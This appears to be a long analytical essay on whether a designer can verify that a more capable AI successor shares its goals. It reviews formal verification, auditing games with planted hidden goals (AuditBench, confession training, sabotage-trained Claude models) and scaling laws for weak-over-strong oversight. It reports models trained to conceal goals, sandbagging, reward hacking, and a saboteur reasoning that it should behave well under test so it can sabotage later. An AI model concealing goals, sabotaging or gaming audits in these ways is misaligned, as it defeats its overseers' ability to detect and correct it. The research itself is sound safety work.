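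Having two checkers matters because a clever prover might find a bug in one. It might also prove a subtly different statement from the intended one. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a separate program to compare its final statement with the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Human readers did not have to follow the argument itself. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard notes that Claude took a different route from the modern one he had been formalising, which made no difference to the checker.

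The designer can therefore make the successor find the proof. The antibiotics manager would write down a property, and the successor would have to prove it has that property before taking over. The manager would then run the kernel to check the proof. The Löbian obstacle does not arise, because the manager checks this proof itself instead of having to trust its successor's proofs in advance. If the property covers all of the successor's future conduct, one check is enough. A more capable successor may need a longer proof because it is more complicated, but it is also better able to find a short one. This is the strongest practical argument against the idea that verification must take more work as the capability gap widens.

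Requiring a proof has other drawbacks. The manager has to reject a good successor that can't find one, and it has to specify the right property to prove.

### What the proofs left out

The remaining risk after a proof lies mostly in whatever the proof did not cover. *Who Watches the Watchers*, for example, describes a file-compression library that ten AI agents built and verified in Lean, and an attempt to break it with 105 million fuzzing runs. The runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two bugs. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and the other let an attacker stall the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) points out that both were outside what the proofs covered.

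People can also misjudge how much of a system a proof covers. Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software, a rival firm, then reported three in its *Cryspen Series* (2026). Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reasonably argues that proofs can rule out whole classes of error and let testers concentrate on what is left, though the company also began rewriting its documentation to make the limits clearer. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a bug was found in a system even though engineers had proved strong properties of some of its parts.

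These failures are far fewer than in ordinary software, but they happened without anyone trying to cause them. A successor whose goals differed from its designer's would have a reason to look for what the proof doesn't cover.

### Proofs about trained networks

These proofs all concern programs that people or AI systems wrote as code. A trained network is also a program, but its weights come with no explanation of why they work, so the obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal later worked on the project with Theorem.

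*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method. Researchers first form an explanation E of how a network with weights θ does its task. They then write a verifier V(θ, E), a program that returns a provable lower bound on the network's true accuracy. A bad explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false, so the designer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the explanation, and the successor could write one about itself.

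The test case was a small network, a transformer with one layer, that reads K numbers and outputs the largest. With K = 4 and 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. Running them all gives the exact accuracy. But the network turns out to work in a simple way: it gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can use this as follows:

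1. Fix the largest number, say 50.
2. Instead of trying every combination of the other three, calculate from the weights how much attention each smaller number could draw away from 50, and how far it could push the output towards a wrong answer.
3. Assume the most harmful values.
4. If 50 still wins, every combination covered by that assumption is correct.

This needs on the order of 64³ cases, or about 262,000, roughly 64 times fewer. Even shorter proofs replace the network's tables of weights with simpler approximations and allow for the largest error each approximation could cause.

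Shorter proofs usually give looser bounds. A proof that treats attention and copying separately must allow for the most harmful case of each occurring together, even though they may never occur on the same input, so it counts some correct answers as possible mistakes. Better understanding of the mechanism improves this trade-off. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

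Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, the small leftovers that no explanation accounts for. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift the output by 0.1 in either direction. A proof must allow for all of them shifting it the same way, for a total of 10. If their signs are effectively random, the typical total is only about 1. If the right answer leads by 3, the network is nearly always correct, but the proof still fails. These errors can accumulate further with each extra layer.

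Later work moved to somewhat harder tasks, but the networks were not much bigger. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful bound from earlier researchers' explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that explanations people find convincing can leave out a good deal. The original networks lacked the layers of simple nonlinear units that hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made progress on these layers, again using small networks, which they trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock).

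All these networks are tiny even compared with the maze network. The evidence on proofs about trained networks therefore points the opposite way from the evidence on ordinary software. A compact proof takes little work to check, but someone must first understand the network well enough to write one, and so far that seems much harder for larger networks.

### Estimating where proof is too strict

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with judgements about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory non-profit, has pursued this idea for several years. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it, by treating quantities as independent unless they have found a reason not to.

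Suppose a unit adds up many small inputs, so that its total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The researcher can calculate this without running any tests, then use it in the same calculation for the next layer. If two units tend to be active together, the estimate will be off until the researcher includes that correlation, and the correlations that matter amount to an explanation of the network.

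The natural alternative is sampling, which means running the network on n random inputs and averaging the results. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In ARC's *Competing with Sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman set the goal of using a network's structure to make estimates at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. If this worked for large networks, the computation needed would depend on how much the successor takes to run, and would not increase separately because the successor was more capable than its designer.

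Estimating failure rates from a model's structure is most attractive when failures are rare. Sampling takes around three million tests without a failure to bound the rate at one in a million, while examining the weights might reveal the failure's cause. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs in transformers of up to four layers. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but importance sampling worked better still.

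Matching sampling is also proving hard on networks that look trivial. In *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC published a collection of very small networks that nobody had fully explained. One takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC had worked out how versions with 10 and 32 parameters solve shorter forms of this task, but left the version with 432 parameters as an open challenge. An estimate also provides less assurance than a proof, because a successor could be far worse than estimated if its weights had a hidden structure that the estimate missed.

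### Nobody has written "shares my goals" as a formula

Even if proofs about large networks became easy to produce, the manager would still have to specify what to prove. The properties proved so far are memory safety, agreement with a specification, and accuracy on a task with known right answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, describe the same difficulty in ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic asked an AI model to formalise some code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They count this as a real success at finding bugs, but say it does not settle whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system.

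The cheapest projects above avoided that work by reusing an existing specification. In Theorem's translations, "correct" meant having the same meaning as the original, so a tool could generate each statement automatically. The manager could similarly require the successor to give the same answer as the manager on every input. That requirement is formal, but it rules out any improvement. A successor worth building has to act differently, so the specification has to separate the differences the manager would welcome from those it wouldn't.

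The manager could instead copy Anthropic's approach and turn its mock trials into a statement about all possible trials. This worked for crashes because a formal model of the processor already defines a crash, but no such model defines a falsified trial. The manager could ask for a proof that the successor never alters a stored result, but then the successor could choose unsuitable patients or stop a trial on the day the results looked best. Each added rule makes the formula longer, and a more capable successor is better at finding ways to falsify a trial that the formula still allows.

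Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, a programme set out by Dalrymple and colleagues, reply that the designer can leave goals out and ask for a proof that, within a model of the world, forbidden effects are very unlikely. For example, the manager might require that the chance of a patient getting a toxic dose stay below one in a million. The proof could also cover each plan instead of the network that produced it, which avoids the problem of unreadable weights. This approach of ruling out effects seems the best available answer to the specification problem, because a list of forbidden outcomes is much easier to write than a goal.

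Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the underlying model and measurements are accurate. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove much about a new drug. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build better models, and a model can account for its uncertainty by allowing for a range of possible effects. But a wide range makes it harder to prove any plan safe, so the manager would have to reject many good plans. And if the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, then even with a proven risk limit of one in a million, it can conclude only that the total risk is at most about 5%.

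That figure could get worse as the capability gap widens. The compression library's faults were accidental, and fuzzing happened to hit them. A capable successor with other goals would deliberately look for a plan that passes the check but exploits an error in the model. The more its understanding of biology exceeds the manager's, the more such errors it can find. Keeping the model good enough would take more and more work, even though checking each proof would still take little.

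The programme also addresses a narrower question than whether a successor shares its designer's goals. A successor that never exceeds the limits may still spend the budget on drugs nobody needs. The manager would have to judge the successor's usefulness by its results, and could recover from a disappointing year but not from a mass poisoning.

Proofs are already practical for the software around a successor. The manager could run the successor on a verified kernel that allows access to the trial database only through one small program, and commission a proof that this program never overwrites an entry. The successor then couldn't change a result after recording it, though it could still record a false one.

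## Auditing experiments: finding hidden goals planted in models

A verified program that guards the trial database limits what a successor can do, but it gives no evidence about the successor's goals. To investigate those goals, the manager has to search the successor's behaviour and weights, and it needs to know how often such a search fails. Auditors can't measure this failure rate on ordinary models because nobody knows their true goals. If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditors may have missed it.

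In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a goal and to hide it. Auditors who don't know the goal examine the model and report what they think it is. Because the first team knows the goal, it can count the auditors' misses. If it includes some models with no planted goal, it can also count false alarms. Auditing games are the only setting where researchers can directly measure the error rate of a goal check.

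### The first game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden goal they planted involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They trained a language model on invented documents about systematic errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to admit this when questioned.

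The model went on to exploit errors that it had only read about. Habits learned from practicing specific exploits would not have extended to these errors, so the model seems to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal. The successful teams searched the training data, used tricks to get the model to reveal its goal, and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of a model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can then try to label the features.

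Only one team had restricted access, so the result is weak evidence that access made the difference, but it does give a rough idea of the labour involved. If four people worked the full three days, the audit took 12 person-days, or nearly $10,000 at $100 an hour. A designer that trains its own successor would have the same access as the winners, though the training data may not always reveal a bad goal. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

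### Agents in place of human auditors

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are too scarce for a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced them with AI agents that can start afresh any number of times. An investigator agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data won Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early hypothesis without looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

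That is about what four independent agents, each with a 13% success rate, would achieve if someone always recognised a correct report (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Ten such agents would reach 75%. Pooling therefore helps less than these figures suggest, because agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes and someone still has to pick out the correct report. The 13% may also be too high for a new model, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

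Two other agents did narrower jobs. One designs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person then has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces, which shifts much of the labour from asking questions to judging answers.

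### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A test on one model with one hidden goal can't show which auditing tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others are narrow, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

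The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictitious AI system called PRISM-4, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, which a successor with something to hide presumably would not do. So the researchers had another AI get confessions from a model playing the same part, edited the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models further. The milder treatment trained a model only to imitate the edited replies. The harsher one used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to train it to avoid the original confessions as well. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two treatments produced 56 models.

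The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged that any guess was right. The table gives the success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report across all 56 models.

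| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sends messages and sets standing instructions. | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of the target's reply, has the target write the user's message, or has it continue plain text. | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent reads all the results. | 51.6% |
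| User sampling with a helper | As above | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | As above | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads summaries of the 50 most worrying of about 318 conversations held by Petri, an automated tester. | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds to the target's internal activity a pattern linked to honest answers. | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box checks with a helper. The same checks without the helper, shown in the second row, were unhelpful because the agent used them badly on its own. It did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it could write the start of a reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. The helper made up for this by trying many different prompts. This suggests that a designer can make audits succeed considerably more often with a small amount of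 extra computing. A batch of 100 replies, each limited to 128 tokens, comes to at most 12,800 tokens.

The whole experiment was also cheap. Each combination of tool and target took 16 runs, so 13 configurations and 56 targets required 11,648 runs, in which the agent wrote about 290 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that is about $1,500, or 13 cents per run. This excludes the tokens that the agent read and that the other models wrote, but even at ten times the price, a run would cost only a little over a dollar.

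### How training affected the audits

Text completion with a helper succeeded far more often on models trained on descriptions of a behaviour than on models trained on examples of it. On description-trained models, it succeeded 86.6% of the time with the milder treatment and 82.6% with the harsher one. The overall average of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% on example-trained models. This is probably because description-trained models have learned sentences that state their behaviour and can produce similar ones when they continue a piece of text, while example-trained models have learned no such sentences.

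Training models not to confess made their hidden behaviour harder to identify. Across all the tools, agents identified it in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from descriptions and received the milder form of this training. The average was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and received the harsher form. On that group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

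Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group a future frontier model will resemble. Planning for the hardest group seems safer. A successor gets most of its goals from being rewarded for what it does, which is closer to learning from examples than to reading a description of itself. A company could also cause concealment by accident if it trains its model not to say alarming things about its motives.

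Another reason to treat the success rates cautiously is that AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms. The researchers told the agent to identify a planted behaviour, gave it ten guesses and included no clean models. An auditor that always reports ten possible behaviours is useful only if somebody can check them.

### Looking inside or asking more questions

White-box tools did worse on AuditBench than one might expect from the first game. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes a middle layer's activity into words, and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity). On the easiest group of targets, the five together raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the harsher treatment, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

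Interpretability tools helped most when they gave the agent a topic to investigate. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to particular laws. On the easiest target models, an agent that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, the agent saw features connected with AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used helpers.

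In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering hindered the agent, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them.

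In other games, inside access appeared to help auditors. In Marks and colleagues' game, the only team with neither the weights nor the training data failed, and Anthropic found that both interpretability tools and the data search were key to its agents' wins. Taylor and colleagues' *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports in its title that such audits miss another kind of hidden behaviour.

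These results are consistent with each other if an audit's success depends on whether an auditor might think of a question that reveals the behaviour. Most of the AuditBench behaviours appear when an auditor raises the right subject, so asking more questions works. A sandbagging model, however, may answer every question just as a weaker model would. The manager's worry, that a successor will behave well until it controls real trials, seems closer to sandbagging.

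White-box tools are also improving. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction works only if the descriptions carry information about the activity, but the training doesn't require them to be true. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed those with baseline methods and could succeed even without the model's training data. The tool also revealed cases in which a Claude model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which would be hard to detect with a black-box check.

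How much more compute it takes to audit a larger successor depends on the tool. An agent that only chats with the successor needs compute only for the conversations. A natural language autoencoder requires the designer to train two further copies of the successor, and a sparse autoencoder requires a new dictionary for each new base model, so both need more compute for larger successors.

Probes need the least compute to run of any white-box tool. A simple probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a model the size of Llama 3.3, that takes 8,192 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the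 task. The company built probes that detect this signal as the model works.

But a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. To build one for falsified trials, the manager would need cases in which the successor knowingly falsified something, or cases of similar dishonesty that the manager hoped would look the same inside the model. A probe for reward hacking also detects misconduct as it happens, so it is better suited to monitoring a successor at work than to deciding whether to deploy it.

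### Training a model to confess

A designer could also train the successor to answer honestly when asked about its goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two examples, one with a correct answer from the model and one with a false answer. They then asked the model whether its answer was true, and it learned to reply honestly in both cases. None of the 770 examples mentioned hidden goals.

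The model then received tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, each with a secret objective that it was instructed to keep confidential. A travel assistant, for example, had to book only American Airlines flights, regardless of price. When asked, the model always denied having a secret objective without the extra training, but nearly always admitted it with the training. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases. This implies that asking the model revealed about 97% of the objectives.

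Getting the details of the hidden objective was harder. A series of four questions recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story did not change the share recovered in three out of four tasks. Questions about harm worked less well than a direct question about a hidden objective.

If each example is about 100 tokens long, three passes through the data come to about 230,000 tokens, or $6 at an assumed $25 per million. No other check in these experiments offers such a low error rate for so little money. In every task, however, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it had been given. A goal trained into the weights may be much harder for a model to describe. Many of the AuditBench models did confess to trained-in behaviours before the researchers trained them not to, which gives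 some reason for hope. An obvious next experiment would be to give the hardest AuditBench targets this honesty training and see whether they confess again.

The honesty training did not stop the model from pursuing the objective, and the model kept evading an AI monitor about as often as before. A designer could therefore give this training to a copy of the successor, question the copy, and deploy the original if the answers were good. This would work only if the training had not changed the copy's goals.

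### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two versions with no such training so that the auditing game could measure false alarms. Petri ran about 2,100 conversations, starting from about 700 different instructions. A researcher who did similar work on Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which of the five models had been trained to sabotage.

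The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and the chance for each innocent model below 50%. Petri's report identified only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage correctly. Averaging the scores hid this evidence, because even the innocent models sometimes behaved oddly. If ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct and the others average 2, the overall average is only 2.04. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

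The time this took is encouraging. Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each, while reading 2,100 conversations at five minutes apiece would take 175 hours. But the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model doing slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, because this looks like honest error. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance with what it is capable of, which their agents had not yet done well.

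One of the transcripts also shows how an audit might fail. A saboteur received an unauthorised order to release another model. It reasoned that if the order was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the claimed authority, found that it didn't exist and refused. The company would have wanted it to refuse, so only its written reasoning revealed its intent to sabotage.

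### If single neurons are readable

Much of the expense of inspecting a network comes from the belief that its neurons, the units that each output a single number, can't be interpreted directly. Researchers had found many neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts before studying them.

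In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was largely mistaken. He works at Goodfire and had helped publish some of the original evidence for it. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

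Two other teams have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. A judge model could use these to tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched off neurons and simulated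 them from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

If these results hold, a designer can begin inspecting a successor without first training another network to interpret it. Most of the remaining cost comes from describing neurons, which AI agents can do. Llama 3.3 has about 2.3 million neurons, so describing them all would cost about $230,000 if each description cost 10 cents. This is far more than the cost of an AuditBench run but small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

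The work of inspection still grows with the successor. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needs about 14,000, and the largest, with 27 billion, needs about 286,000. The number of neurons an inspector might have to follow therefore grew twentyfold as model size grew a hundredfold. In the other three model families, the number grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1, also more slowly than model size. Model size isn't the same as capability, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how the work of inspection might grow, and it suggests that the work increases steadily but less than proportionally to size.

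A designer can save more if the successor is a retrained version of a model the designer already understands. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using the neurons required no labelled examples, but they usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on such examples. A completely new successor has no original to compare it with, and in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

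Understanding individual neurons is also not enough to identify a model's goal. Any competent successor to the manager would have neurons for drug trials, fraud and regulators. Whether it intends to falsify results depends on how thousands of such neurons combine when it makes a decision. In the maze study, some channels tracked the cheese, but they did not fully explain how the small network sought it.

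### When the audit finds nothing

The manager began with 1,000 candidate successors, 100 of which had the wrong goal. If the audit catches 22% of those, as on the hardest AuditBench targets, and raises no false alarms, 978 candidates pass and 78 of them have the wrong goal. The chance that a passing candidate has the wrong goal falls only from 10% to 8%. If the audit catches 58%, the chance falls to about 4.5%. To get it below 1%, the audit has to catch at least 91 of the 100.

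The number of repeated audits needed to reach that level depends on how hard the behaviour is to find. At the average success rate of 22%, ten independent audits would find the goal about 92% of the time, but some behaviours are much harder to find than others. The agent with only chat identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found the scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16, even on the easiest targets. At that rate, the manager would need 38 runs for a 91% chance of success. The text the agent writes would cost about $5, but the runs would produce 380 accusations. If an expert spent ten minutes on each, checking them would take 63 hours and cost $6,300 at $100 an hour.

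Even these figures may be optimistic for a real successor, because planted goals are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a goal that emerged over a whole training run might be spread more widely. Researchers also plant goals they can describe in a sentence, so that a judge can mark the auditor's answer. A successor's goal might have no such description, and it might be close to the manager's goal in every familiar situation and differ only in situations that neither the manager nor an auditor has imagined.

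The auditors in these games were also usually at least as capable as their targets. Claude Haiku 4.5 is stronger than Llama 3.3, and a human expert helped catch the Claude saboteurs. The manager would be auditing a model more capable than itself, which might recognise the audit and work out what the auditor hoped to see. Success rates from games between near equals might not hold in that case.

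## Experiments on the capability gap: how oversight success falls

To learn how oversight fares when the overseer is clearly weaker, researchers have to vary the capability gap on purpose and count the failures. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) does this more systematically than any other study. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let weaker systems supervise stronger ones. In the study, language models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent, called Houdini, tries to get away with something and an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop it.

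### From general ability to skill at oversight

Every model played every other model in both roles, and received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins 50% of the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points behind, and about 1% at 800.

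Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately from skill at a particular game. They used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, which they concede is an imperfect proxy. They then assumed that game skill depends on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model can't play at all, so extra ability makes no difference. Above it, skill rises linearly with general ability. Past a second threshold, skill levels off because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

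One experiment used a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Among the middle ones, models with more general ability played better. The best models found the winning strategy (always leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16), so more general ability could not improve their play.

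The slope of the middle stage matters most for verification cost. A model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 100 points at the game if the slope is 1, and 200 if the slope is 2. The overseer and the opponent have separate slopes.

### Four games

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
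|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one hidden enemy among them | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The overseer's; the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether someone has altered a program to misbehave | The opponent's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The overseer's; the opponent's stays flat | 9.4% |

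Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the rates in the other three games, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three, a player who acts at random almost never wins. None of these figures is close to what a designer would want. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US goal of keeping the frequency of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year.

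The estimates also rely heavily on extrapolation. The weakest model in the study had a general rating of 1,103 and the strongest 1,377, so no two players were more than 274 points apart. To estimate results for a 400-point gap, the researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that skill would not level off. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure applies to a gap that no game tested. The models were all available by April 2025, and today's are much stronger.

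The steep slope for opponents in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks, because stronger models were only better at producing an altered program that worked. Working programs were no more likely to get past the reviewer if a stronger model had written them. In Wargames, overseers gain more from extra ability than opponents do but still nearly always lose at this gap, presumably because they start so far behind.

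Of the four games, Mafia is the closest match to goal verification, because the villagers have to work out from a player's conduct which side it is on. The other three concern a single answer, a program or a sequence of moves. In all four, the researchers assigned the opponent its aim in a prompt, and the overseer could not look inside the opponent or rerun it in a thousand other situations, both of which the manager of the antibiotics programme could do with its successor. The manager can therefore infer very little about its own chances from the percentages. The method is more useful, because a designer could measure how fast its own check improves with the checker's ability and how fast successors get better at passing it without sharing the designer's goals, then use the two slopes to forecast when the check will stop working.

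### When small steps help

The chain that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, in which each checked agent helps to check the next, is a form of *nested oversight*. Engels and colleagues work out when it beats a single leap. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final successor, and D the gap between the same two in game skill. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

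[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

Suppose the manager is 400 points less capable than the successor it wants, so G = 400. If D = 0, the manager is still as good at checking as the successor is at evading the check. If D = 400, the manager is as far behind in this skill as in general ability.

| Steps | Each step, D = 0 | Whole chain, D = 0 | Each step, D = 400 | Whole chain, D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
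| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

As before, smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. When D = 0, an overseer as capable as its opponent would be 400 points ahead of it in the game. With that lead, two steps work well, but four are too many. When D = 400, equally capable players are evenly matched, so even the smallest step succeeds only about half the time, and the manager does best to take a single step. Smaller steps therefore help only if the overseer has a large enough lead at equal ability. By the same formula, two steps beat one over this distance only if that lead is more than about 174 points.

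A designer that wants safety, and not just the best available odds, needs the overseer to have a much larger lead: about 1,200 points in every game to reduce the risk per handover to the 0.1% that a chain of ten requires. With ten steps of 40 points, the overseer would need to be 1,240 points ahead at equal ability. The estimates suggest that the lead is far smaller than that in all four games.

With equal slopes, the overseer's lead stays the same up the chain. If the overseer's skill has a slope of 1 and the opponent's only 0.5, every 400 points of general ability adds 200 points to the lead. A step that succeeds 50% of the time at the bottom then succeeds 76% of the time 400 points higher and 91% of the time 800 points higher. The check gets easier as the systems get stronger, so the designer can keep the risk constant while putting fewer resources into each step or taking bigger steps.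 If the slopes are reversed, success falls from 50% to 24% and then 9%, and the designer has to put in more and more resources to keep the risk constant. Checks get easier up the chain in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and harder in Backdoor Code. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a limited range of gaps, and a single step is best beyond that range.

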